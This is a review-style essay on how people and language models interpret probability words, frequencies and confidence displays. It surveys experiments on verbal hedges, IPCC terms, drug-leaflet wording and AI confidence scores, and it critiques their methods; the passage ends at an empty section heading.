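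The same comparison is easy to set up for a language model. A researcher can ask the model for its confidence after each of 50 answers, then ask how many of the 50 were right. If the earlier figures are still in the conversation, the model could average them, so it would be better to ask for the total separately. Even then, a reply such as "42 out of 50" would be a second estimate, not a count of answers that had been checked.

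### From the group to one's own case

A reader may understand the class and still think that her own case is different. Pighin and colleagues raised this worry about natural frequencies. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Motivated Interpretations of Survival Rates in Icon Arrays*, tested a possible remedy with 399 American women, who imagined that they were about to give birth extremely early, at 22 weeks. A grid of icons showed that either 15 or 45 of 100 such babies survive with intensive care. Half of the women then reported how many babies out of 100 would survive. The others reported what the grid meant for their own baby, as a percentage chance of survival.

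Almost all the women gave the correct number, 99% in the first group and 92% in the second. They then moved an unnumbered slider to show what they believed "at a gut level" about their own baby's chance of survival. Among those who had only reported the count, the average position was 41% of the way along the scale when 15 in 100 babies survive, and 56% when 45 do. The women who had worked out their own baby's chance were not significantly less optimistic.

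The women gave lower ratings when asked about drawing a blue marble from a jar with the same odds, so the slider itself did not cause their optimism. Many were aware of that optimism, with 49% saying they would be more hopeful than the doctor's numbers suggested. Their gut beliefs also correlated with their choices. Of the women whose belief was above the median, 91% chose intensive care, compared with 41% of the rest, while the survival rate shown on the grid made no significant difference. The belief may not have caused the choice, because a woman determined to try everything might have moved the slider up for that reason.

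One group gave a count for 100 babies and the other gave a percentage for one baby, so the experiment changed two things at once. It was also hypothetical, and few questions to a chatbot involve hopes as strong as these. Still, 92% of the women in the second group could turn a group frequency into a figure for their own child, and doing so did not noticeably change what they believed. A chatbot that tells a worried user "15 in 100 people in your situation recover" may therefore gain little by adding "so your own chance is 15%".

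## What "likely" means to people and to language models

A chatbot can avoid percentages and frequencies by writing "probably" or "very likely". According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), speakers overwhelmingly prefer such words because they feel natural and an exact number can imply false precision.

Words also suit vague evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, expresses probabilities in words partly because its authors may disagree about the exact figure. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) explain in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that a word can cover the whole range of opinions and signal that no single value sums up the evidence. Similarly, if a language model states 62% confidence on one attempt and 78%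 on the next, "probably" is a fairer summary than either number.

The people who receive the information are less attached to words than the people who give it. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how people without medical training interpret words such as "rare" and "likely". In 10 of the 12 samples asked about preferences, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. Doctors often give them only words. In one survey, family physicians used numbers or charts in 27% of the visits in which they described a patient's cardiovascular risk. A chatbot's users receive information, as patients do, so the speakers' preference for words is a weak reason for a chatbot to avoid numbers. It may be a better reason with users who are poor with numbers, because they are less comfortable with numerical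 risks.

### How far readers differ

Andreadis and colleagues pooled the studies that asked people to put a number on a word:

| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% and 21% | 0% and 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% and 27% | 0% and 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% and 62% | Not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34% and 71% | 10% and 100% |
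| Probable | 70% | 66% and 74% | 20% and 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% and 94% | Not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% and 93% | 20% and 100% |

The individual extremes come from only four studies, and one careless participant can widen a range. But people disagree widely even setting outliers aside. In an experiment by Budescu and colleagues, a quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The traveller's threshold for skipping the call is about 92%, so whether "very likely" justifies skipping it depends on who says it.

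People seldom notice that they interpret words like "likely" differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews suggest each person interprets a word fairly consistently, although other studies have found that context can shift the meaning. Someone who always takes "likely" to mean at least 75% has no obvious way to discover that her colleague takes it to mean at least 50%.

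### Words that inflate small risks

An authority can assign everyday words meanings that differ greatly from how the words are read. In 1998 the European Commission told manufacturers to call a side effect "common" in medicine leaflets if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients, and "rare" if it affects between 0.01% and 0.1%. The average readings in the table are 59% for "common" and 10% for "rare".

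In *Words or numbers?* (2014), Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues combined ten randomised trials in which people read short leaflets that gave the frequency of side effects in either the Commission's words or numbers. Readers of "common" estimated the chance of a side effect about 35 percentage points higher than readers of the matching number did, and readers of "rare" estimated it about 10 points higher. People who read the words were also less willing to take the medicine. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the people who read a number gave the right probability. The trials came from two British research groups, and most participants were imagining that they needed the drug.

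These trials test the Commission's definitions as much as they test words. Few people would call a 5% chance "common" in conversation, and a writer who chose words by their ordinary meaning would exaggerate less. For very small probabilities, though, there may be no suitable word. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took "rarely" to mean 7.5% and "almost never" to mean 9.9%. A chatbot that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong on some type of question probably needs to state that rate as a number.

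### The climate panel's fixed vocabulary

The IPCC's definitions are closer to ordinary usage, and its reports include a table of them. Budescu and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They asked 223 people at and around the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences, most taken directly from a 2007 IPCC report, and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. One group received no guidance. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

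| Word | Panel's definition | Median reading without a range in the sentence | Median reading with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no range, 53% of the estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, nearly always on the side closer to 50%. Including a range reduced this share to 41%. The separate table helped much less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant, and the share whose whole interval fitted the definition rose only from 6% to 14% when they could consult the table. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), recommends an adapted version of the table but notes that researchers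 agree in criticising the use of such words on their own.

The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" probably overstate how badly readers misunderstand these words. To test each word equally often, the researchers rewrote four sentences, which gave some of them double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes [...] will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed one of the negatives would give a high number.

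In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. For the two most extreme terms, printing the range beside the word roughly doubled the share of readings that fitted the definition, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". It also made the words' meanings more similar across languages. Even with the range printed, more than 60% of readers gave a number outside it.

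Another remedy is to change the definitions. Budescu says he and his colleagues derived new boundaries from what Americans said the words meant in daily life, then checked them against British and Australian participants' answers. About 40% of interpretations fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's. Authors can use the new boundaries to choose a word for a given probability, though this doesn't change what anyone understands by "very likely".

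### Printing the word and the number together

For a chatbot, the natural version of this format is "very likely (about 90%)". The number limits how far readers' interpretations can differ from the intended meaning, and people who prefer words still get a word. If the model has no basis for an exact figure, it can give a range. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges beside the words gave narrower intervals themselves, so they noticed how precise the statement was. Budescu and colleagues suggest using ranges to distinguish two findings described by the same word, for example "likely (66%–85%)" and "likely (80%–90%)".

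The word can also shift readers' estimates away from the number. Büchter and colleagues found signs of this in one trial with 100 participants, although they had not planned the analysis. Andreadis and colleagues list a later trial by Knapp, Gardner and Woolf with 339 users of a cancer website. Its title reports that combining words and numbers increases the perceived risk of side effects. Both trials concerned medicine leaflets, where official terms such as "common" suggest a far higher chance than the number beside them. A pairing such as "likely (about 70%)" should cause less trouble, because the number is close to what the average reader takes the word to mean.

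### How the question changes the answer

All these averages depend on how researchers ask for the number. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts what it means that triggering an avalanche is "possible", "likely" or "very likely". They assigned each person at random to one of three ways of answering:

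| Way of answering | Share who put "likely" at 50% or less |
|---|---|
| Percentage chance that an avalanche occurs | 18% |
| Certainty, from 0 (no avalanche) to 100 (an avalanche) | 16% |
| Number of avalanches on 100 slopes | 54% |

The average reading of "likely" in the frequency group was just under 50. This group also disagreed more about "likely" and "very likely", so in this study frequencies did not help people express a clearer idea of what the words meant. Ebert and colleagues also put the frequency question to 19 professional forecasters, whose bulletins use these words, and 10 of them placed "likely" at 50 slopes or fewer, including one who said 8.

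Part of the gap may come from a difference in reference class. The frequency question was about 100 slopes, while the percentage question was only about whether "an avalanche occurs". All participants had read the phrase "a given slope" in the introduction, but someone answering in percentages could easily have thought of the whole mountain, where an avalanche is much more probable than on any one slope. Ebert and colleagues suggest instead that people who start from a rare event and spread it over 100 slopes arrive at a low number. They caution that the result may not hold for events that are neither rare nor severe.

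Avalanche forecasts also show why a word's meaning can vary between fields. Forecasters use "likely" for days when the danger is high, yet by one estimate, the chance that a person sets off an avalanche on a given slope on such days is at most 10%. "Unlikely" would be accurate, but Ebert and colleagues consider it irresponsible to describe a 10% chance of being caught in an avalanche that way. They propose instead describing how easily the snow gives way, or how much the danger has risen since yesterday. A chatbot trained on avalanche bulletins, drug leaflets and climate reports has learned from texts that use "likely" and "common" for very different probabilities.

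### How models interpret the words

Language models nevertheless assign numbers to isolated words much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, ten times each, what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with human averages that Mosteller and Youtz (1990) pooled from 20 studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and matched the human averages almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

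For most of the other words, the models' numbers were higher than people's. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The word is a poor choice for any chatbot because people are split between those who put it near zero and those who put it near 50%. The models' numbers for opposites were also more symmetrical. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people.

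If a model chooses words the same way it interprets them, "side effects are unlikely" will leave a reader with a lower estimate than the model's own. Petridis and colleagues suspected that this inflation is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the average difference was only 2.1 percentage points and could be due to chance. The human averages are more than 35 years old, and usage may have changed since.

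To test whether models choose and interpret words consistently, the researchers gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models did worse than a program that ignores the word and always answers 50, which would be off by 25 points on average.

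Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few words cannot recover every number. If its final answers take only *k* different values, the best it can do is divide the scale into *k* equal parts, each 100/*k* wide, and answer with the middle of the right part. The original number is then, on average, a quarter of that width from the middle, so the minimum error is 25/*k*. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, so its minimum was 1.7 points, and the other 2.8 points came from inconsistency or poorly spaced values. With an error this small, GPT-5.5 can usually convert its own words back to roughly the original number, but a human reader may interpret them differently.

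The statement that contains a word like "likely" can distort how a model interprets the word. Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and colleagues that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they judge the statement to be true, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. A developer who uses one model to rate how confident another sounds may therefore get a rating that partly reflects whether the rating model judges the statement to be true.

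### Choosing a word for a known probability

A chatbot that explains a weather or medical forecast has to turn a number into a word. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task with 100 artificial forecasts. Each forecast was a probability distribution that combined one of ten likelihoods, from 5% to 95%, with one of ten degrees of certainty about that likelihood. The model was given 100 values drawn from the distribution, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and had to choose one of the climate panel's seven words for the likelihood and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for the certainty.

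GPT-5.4 gave the same answer every time it was given the same forecast, and its calibration score for likelihood was 0.96 out of 1. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. For certainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. Most of the nine models were small, so the study is weak evidence of how other large models would do.

"Calibration" here measures whether the model gives stronger words to forecasts with higher likelihoods, not whether readers would recover the right number. The score compares every pair of forecasts that received different words. A pair earns one point if the forecast with the stronger word has the higher likelihood, half a point if the likelihoods are equal, and nothing if the order is wrong. The final score is the total divided by the number of pairs, reduced if the model never used some of the words.

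The score depends only on the order of the words, so a model can get a perfect 1 while misleading readers. For example, it could write "exceptionally unlikely" for 5%, "very unlikely" for 15%, "unlikely" for 25%, "about as likely as not" for 35%, "likely" for 45%, "very likely" for 55% and "virtually certain" for everything from 65% up. The order is correct, but the average reader of "likely" would infer about 72% when the true figure is 45%, and a reader of "virtually certain" might take a large risk on a 65% chance.

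The reduction for unused words, by contrast, can penalise a model whose choices are sensible. In one version of the score, a model that orders every forecast correctly but uses only two of the seven phrases gets 0.36. All nine models relied on a few moderate phrases for certainty, such as "somewhat certain", which may partly explain their low scores. Scores also depend on how certainty is measured. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the same answers against the variance of each distribution, GPT-5.4's result rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

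In a separate check that comes closer to what a reader needs, the researchers compared each likelihood with the midpoint of the numerical range that experts and the climate panel assign to the chosen word. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and the other models by 24 to 41. This check still measures agreement with official definitions that the public does not share. If a model follows the panel's table and writes "very likely" for 95%, most people will take it to mean something like 70%.

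The models scored no better when they were given the likelihood directly than when they had to work it out from 100 values. Their difficulty was in choosing the word, and a developer can avoid that problem by having ordinary software print the number or look up the word in a table.

### From a model's hedge back to a number

When a chatbot hedges about its own answer, nobody has given it a probability to describe, but we can still count how often its "very likely" answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in effect in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. For each expression, they found the number that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were correct. On a set of science questions, that number was 36% for "very likely" and 68% for "almost certain", while people rate these expressions at 85% and 92%.

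These numbers are rough. The method gave "likely" a value of 0%, which can hardly be GPT-4o's true success rate when it uses that word, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that values for rare expressions are unstable. GPT-4o is also an old model. Even so, the method can reveal a failure that a dictionary of words cannot. On a set of school mathematics problems, the human ratings predicted GPT-4o's correct answers worse than guessing would, so GPT-4o made slightly more errors when its wording was more confident.

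Chatbots also use many hedges that aren't on any list of standard terms, such as "if memory serves" or "my best guess is". For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 sentences that four language models had written to express an answer with different degrees of confidence. Five people rated each sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the mean for the intended level of confidence, and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

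They used the human ratings to train a small program that reads a sentence and predicts its average rating. On the 1,622 sentences, which they had kept out of the training data, its typical error was about 7 points (mean squared error 51), compared with about 14 points (mean squared error 183) for GPT-5 when asked directly for a number. The program runs on an ordinary computer at almost no cost, so a developer can use it to check thousands of answers or to fine-tune a model to hedge more accurately. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does the reverse, using human averages to choose a hedge for each level of a model's confidence.

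With this program, Tao and colleagues found that most models ordinarily sound barely more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain often helped. On a set of difficult factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4's right answers sounded more confident than its wrong ones 62% of the time without the instruction and 82% with it. For GPT-5, the rate rose only from 50%, which is chance, to 53%.

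The program's accuracy partly reflects how the researchers screened the data, keeping only about a quarter of the 50,000 original ratings. Some of the rejected ratings were clearly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, but others may have come from people who understood the sentence differently. Tao and colleagues accept that both 30% and 70% are reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". If half the users read it as 30% and half as 70%, the average of 50% matches neither reading.

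## Experiments on how people read an AI system's confidence

Researchers who test ways of showing an AI system's confidence use different measures, and a display can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Ask which display people like or find more helpful | People may like a display they misread |
| Trust | Ask people to rate the system | More trust is worse if the answer is wrong |
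| Inferred probability | Ask how likely the answer is to be right | People may not act on what they believe |
| Agreement | Count final answers that match the AI's | Some would have matched anyway |
| Switching | Count people who drop their own answer for the AI's | Covers only cases where the two first disagreed |
| Appropriate reliance | Count switches separately for right and wrong advice | Needs many cases of each kind |

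How often people agree with an AI system can be misleading without a comparison group, because some would have given the same answer anyway. In an experiment with medical questions reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people who saw an AI system's answers agreed with them 81% of the time, while people who never saw those answers gave the same ones 58% of the time.

To measure switching, researchers ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. If the answers are numbers, researchers can also measure how far the person moves toward the AI's answer. A person who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway, which gives a "weight of advice" of 0.5.

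A switching rate alone is weak evidence of whether people rely on the AI at the right times. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI system on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 70 of them. Both switch to the AI's answer 65 times. The first switches at random and gets about 56 questions right. The second switches on 60 of the 70 questions where the AI is right and on 5 of the 30 where it is wrong, and gets 85 right.

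### A frequency format for skin images

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing percentages with frequencies as ways to express an AI system's confidence. Its 50 participants, mostly young and well educated, looked at 15 images of skin lesions, 3 of melanoma and 12 of harmless moles. They classified each image as cancerous or benign, saw an image-recognition program's classification, and then gave a final answer. The program was right on 12 of the 15 images. The participants were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% after seeing the program's advice.

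The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first group saw no confidence figure. The second saw the program's raw score, for example "AI Confidence: 82". The third saw the same score after a correction for overconfidence, "AI Confidence: 72". The fourth read a sentence about 100 similar images.

When the program agreed with people, they almost never changed their minds (6 times in 375), so the useful evidence comes from the 375 cases of disagreement:

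| Display | Did people switch more when the program was more confident? | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence figure | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw score | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Corrected score | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency sentence | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the frequency sentence made people switch to the program's answer more often when the program was more confident. The relationship was strong in that group, and the other three groups showed no such relationship. But people who read the sentence switched from a right answer to the program's wrong one about as often as everyone else. With around 20 cases per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in how often this happened.

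Relying on a program's confidence also doesn't protect people when the program is confidently wrong. The program in the study classified one of the melanomas as benign with a raw score of 94. The share of participants who correctly called the lesion cancer fell from 86% before they saw this result to 46% afterwards.

The sentence also seemed to help when a person and the program agreed on a wrong answer. In those cases, people who read the sentence became 2.5 points less confident on a 100-point scale, while confidence rose by 13 points among people who saw no confidence figure and by 10 points among those who saw the raw score. People who read the sentence did not say they understood the program's confidence any better than the groups that saw scores.

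Each group had about a dozen people. The test of whether switching depended on confidence treated roughly 100 disagreements per group as independent observations, although they came from the same few people and the same 15 images. A few people who paid close attention to the numbers could therefore have strongly influenced the result.

### Two displays with different numbers

A more serious problem is the wording of the sentence shown to the frequency group. The corrected-score group saw "AI Confidence: 72", while the frequency group read that the program would call 72 of 100 similar images benign, and that it would be right about 51 of those 72.

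The 51 comes from multiplying 72% by 72%, which gives 51.8 in 100. In their appendix, Cao and colleagues assume that when *n* images all receive the same score *q* for one class, the program assigns *nq* of them to that class, and *nq*² of these belong there. This would be correct if the program labelled each image at random, with a 72% probability of calling it benign whatever the lesion was.

An ordinary classifier has a fixed cut-off, such as 50%, and calls every image with a higher score benign. The sentence should therefore have said that the program would give all 100 images with a score of 72% the label "benign" and, if the score is well calibrated, be correct for about 72 of them.

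| Corrected score | Counts from the appendix's formula | Counts with a fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 called benign, 36 of them correctly | 100 called benign, 60 of them correctly |
| 72% | 72 called benign, 51 of them correctly | 100 called benign, 72 of them correctly |
| 85% | 85 called benign, 72 of them correctly | 100 called benign, 85 of them correctly |
| 95% | 95 called benign, 90 of them correctly | 100 called benign, 95 of them correctly |

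A reader could get several probabilities from the sentence. Dividing 51 by 72 gives 71%, which is almost exactly the intended figure. But someone who remembers "51 out of 100" will think the program is barely better than a coin toss. The appendix's formula implies that the program is right on only 60 of the 100 images, including the 8 or so that it would correctly call cancer.

This matters for the main result because the last count in the sentence changes faster than the score. When the score rises 35 points, from 60% to 95%, the count rises by 54, from 36 to 90. The sentence made the difference between doubtful and confident advice look larger, which could by itself explain why people's switching followed that difference. The sentence is also longer than "AI Confidence: 72" and mentions a group of similar images. The experiment is good evidence that this sentence affected people differently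 from a bare score, but it does not show that the frequency format was the reason.

An earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) also seems to favour frequencies, though the benefit may come from showing confidence in any form. According to Cao and colleagues, the experiment presented a model's confidence in a frequency format, which helped people adjust their trust in the model but did not make their decisions more accurate. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, explain why accuracy did not improve. People accepted the model's advice more often when its confidence was high, but they struggled with the same cases as the model, so they gained little by rejecting its low-confidence advice. Both accounts of the experiment describe a contrast between high and low confidence, and neither mentions a comparison with percentages.

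### Counts and percentages for heart disease

Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, avoided the error in Cao's sentence by using a track record. Their 86 participants imagined living in a retirement village where an AI system predicts who is at risk of coronary heart disease. In each of four scenarios, they read a description of themselves, guessed their risk, and saw the system's prediction with a short explanation. They rated on a 7-point scale how likely they were to accept the prediction, then rated it again after seeing the system's confidence.

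In the percentage version, people read that the AI was 90% confident, based on its past performance. The frequency version included the same statement and added that, out of 200 residents "like you", of the same age, blood pressure and triglyceride level, the AI had correctly predicted that 180 (90%) were at risk. One group of 29 people saw only the percentage version, 28 saw only the frequency version, and another 29 saw both, always with the percentage version first.

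The format did not reliably affect acceptance. Among people who saw only one version, the average rating rose by 0.15 points with the percentage and 0.10 with the frequency. Among those who saw both, it fell by 0.14 with the percentage and rose by 0.16 with the frequency, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The size of the percentage mattered much more. A confidence of 90% raised acceptance by about half a point. A confidence of 65% lowered it by 0.25 points among people who saw one version and by 0.51 among those who saw both, even though such a prediction is more likely to be right than wrong. People may have assumed, before seeing any figure, that the system was right more than 65% of the time.

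Preferences were far more lopsided. When people who had seen both versions chose the one that would improve the explanation, the results over 116 choices per question were:

| Would make the explanation | Chose the percentage | Chose the frequency version |
|---|---|---|
| More complete | 14 | 90 |
| More relevant or less misleading | 8 | 83 |
| More helpful for understanding the AI | 17 | 85 |
| More useful for deciding | 10 | 90 |

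This is weak evidence for the frequency format, because the frequency version included everything in the percentage version and also told people what the confidence was based on, how many similar residents there were and what made them similar. Anyone who wanted a more complete explanation would choose it. Zukerman and Maruf acknowledge that its greater length could have influenced the ratings, but point out that padding the percentage version would have changed its content too. Among people who saw only one version, the two received similar ratings.

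The experiment also varied the number of similar residents. In the group that saw only the frequency version, acceptance rose by 0.43 points when the record covered 200 people and fell by 0.23 when it covered 20. Being more cautious about the smaller record is reasonable, because 18 of 20 is consistent with a true success rate from about 70% to 97%, while 180 of 200 narrows the range to 85% to 93%. "90%" alone doesn't show this difference. A track record has the advantage of stating the number of cases, though a percentage can state it too ("90% of 200 cases").

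This effect may have another explanation, because people saw only four of the eight combinations of prediction, confidence and group size. The group of 200 appeared with a confident "at risk" prediction and a doubtful "not at risk" one, and the group of 20 appeared with a doubtful "at risk" prediction and a confident "not at risk" one. If people react more strongly to the AI's confidence when the news is bad, the results would look like an effect of group size even if nobody noticed the group sizes. People who saw both versions showed no clear effect of group size.

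Zukerman and Maruf chose the percentages and group sizes themselves, and did not ask people how likely they thought each prediction was to be right. Their results therefore cover only acceptance and preference, not whether someone who reads "180 (90%)" ends up with a more accurate belief than someone who reads "90%".

### What chatbot users take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who used AI chatbots at least weekly and showed them designs such as "85% confidence" beneath an answer about a drug's side effects. Some participants took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during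 the interview.

Most of the eight preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. But in the researchers' survey of 1,000 American AI users, asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the two least common ways to check an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. Depending on the group, it came with a label, a percentage, a speech bubble, icons for its sources, icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing. The versions that expressed confidence showed it as either high or low, and the percentages were 85% and 30%.

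On a 5-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The gap is about 0.16 standard deviations, roughly as large as the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers. Taken literally, "30%" means that an answer is probably wrong, but people still rated low-confidence answers well above the midpoint on average. That average covers all four ways of expressing confidence, but Warren and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between them.

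Percentages received the lowest trust ratings, significantly lower than labels or source icons, although the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. Half of the people in the percentage group read "30%", and distrust is the right response to an answer that is 30% likely to be right, so the low ratings do not make percentages a worse display.

After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on a 5-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. High stated confidence made the fall larger. The experiment had no frequency condition, so it doesn't show whether "85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would have prevented any of the misreadings from the interviews.

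### Hedges and where they appear

Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. For all three models tested, these estimates were further from the model's true success rate than its internal probabilities were. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people gave high estimates to answers that were often wrong.

People's estimates were lowest when an answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure" and highest with "I am sure". This held for every model and both types of question. People therefore respond to hedges in the intended direction, but whether this helps them depends on whether the hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

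Kim and colleagues added hedges at random to answers from a fictional AI search engine. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Some had no AI system, and the others saw the search engine's answers, four of which were right. In two of the groups with AI, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...").

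| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference, lowering agreement and raising accuracy. People in that group also said they were less willing to use the system in future, although they did not rate it less trustworthy.

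It may seem odd that random hedges helped. The explanation lies in the system's poor accuracy. The AI was right half the time, while people without it got 74% of the questions right, so almost anything that made people rely on it less would improve their answers. An exploratory analysis shows both sides of the trade:

| Type of hedge | Correct when the AI was right, without and with a hedge | Correct when the AI was wrong, without and with a hedge |
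|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% and 89% | 44% and 52% |
| Impersonal | 95% and 83% | 33% and 48% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 8 when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same with a better system, first-person hedges added at random would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. Current chatbots exceed both figures on many kinds of question, so the results don't justify adding hedges everywhere. People would probably react differently to a system that was usually right.

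Poelitz and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which hedges appeared only where the AI had made a mistake. In recordings of a puzzle task, a person described a piece and an AI system chose one from a set of similar pieces. The 210 participants, who could see the AI's message but usually not the piece it had chosen, judged whether the AI had chosen correctly. With the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and the researchers added hedges to those about wrong choices, participants accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

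No real system could place its hedges this well, because it would have to identify which of its choices were wrong. The researchers therefore also tested hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. That uncertainty was only slightly better than chance at identifying mistakes, and people who followed these hedges did not make better decisions. How well a model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones limits how much any wording, including a frequency format, can help.

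### A confidence for each step or word

A single uncertainty score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each argument for or against the main claim. A fourth saw each word highlighted in red, with darker shades for words the model was less certain of.

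More detailed information about the AI's uncertainty did not make people more careful. Those who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. Figures for the whole answer or for each argument did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw a figure for each argument also did fewer internet searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they relied on the figures instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

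Relying on the figures instead of checking the answers was risky, because the researchers deliberately did not select answers for accurate uncertainty. They wanted to reproduce how current methods behave.

The three displays also differed in the source of their confidence information. For whole answers and arguments, the model wrote out its confidence in words or numbers, while the highlights came from the probabilities with which it had generated each word. A model can split its probability between two words that mean the same thing, so a dark highlight does not necessarily mark a doubtful fact. Participants who saw pale highlights on most of the text may have concluded that the answer was sound, which would explain the increase in agreement, but the experiment did not test this.

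### People who know the subject

In most of these experiments, people knew little about the subject and had limited ability to tell whether the AI was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, studied 23 experienced quiz players in competitive matches. On some questions, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One question asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI system's answer was carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other's was nitrogen, with 87%. The team kept its answer, but would have lost the points if it had switched to the answer with the higher confidence score.

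When people and AI disagreed, using the stated confidence to decide whom to believe worked about as well as guessing. Confidence scores from different systems are also hard to compare, because the systems may differ in calibration.

Even so, the teams did better with AI than either people or AI did alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and let a wrong one mislead them in 1.7%. They had the most trouble when one AI system agreed with their own mistake and the other had the right answer, which they failed to take 64.5% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers, so these players seem to have benefited from reasons they could check. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

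### The missing trial

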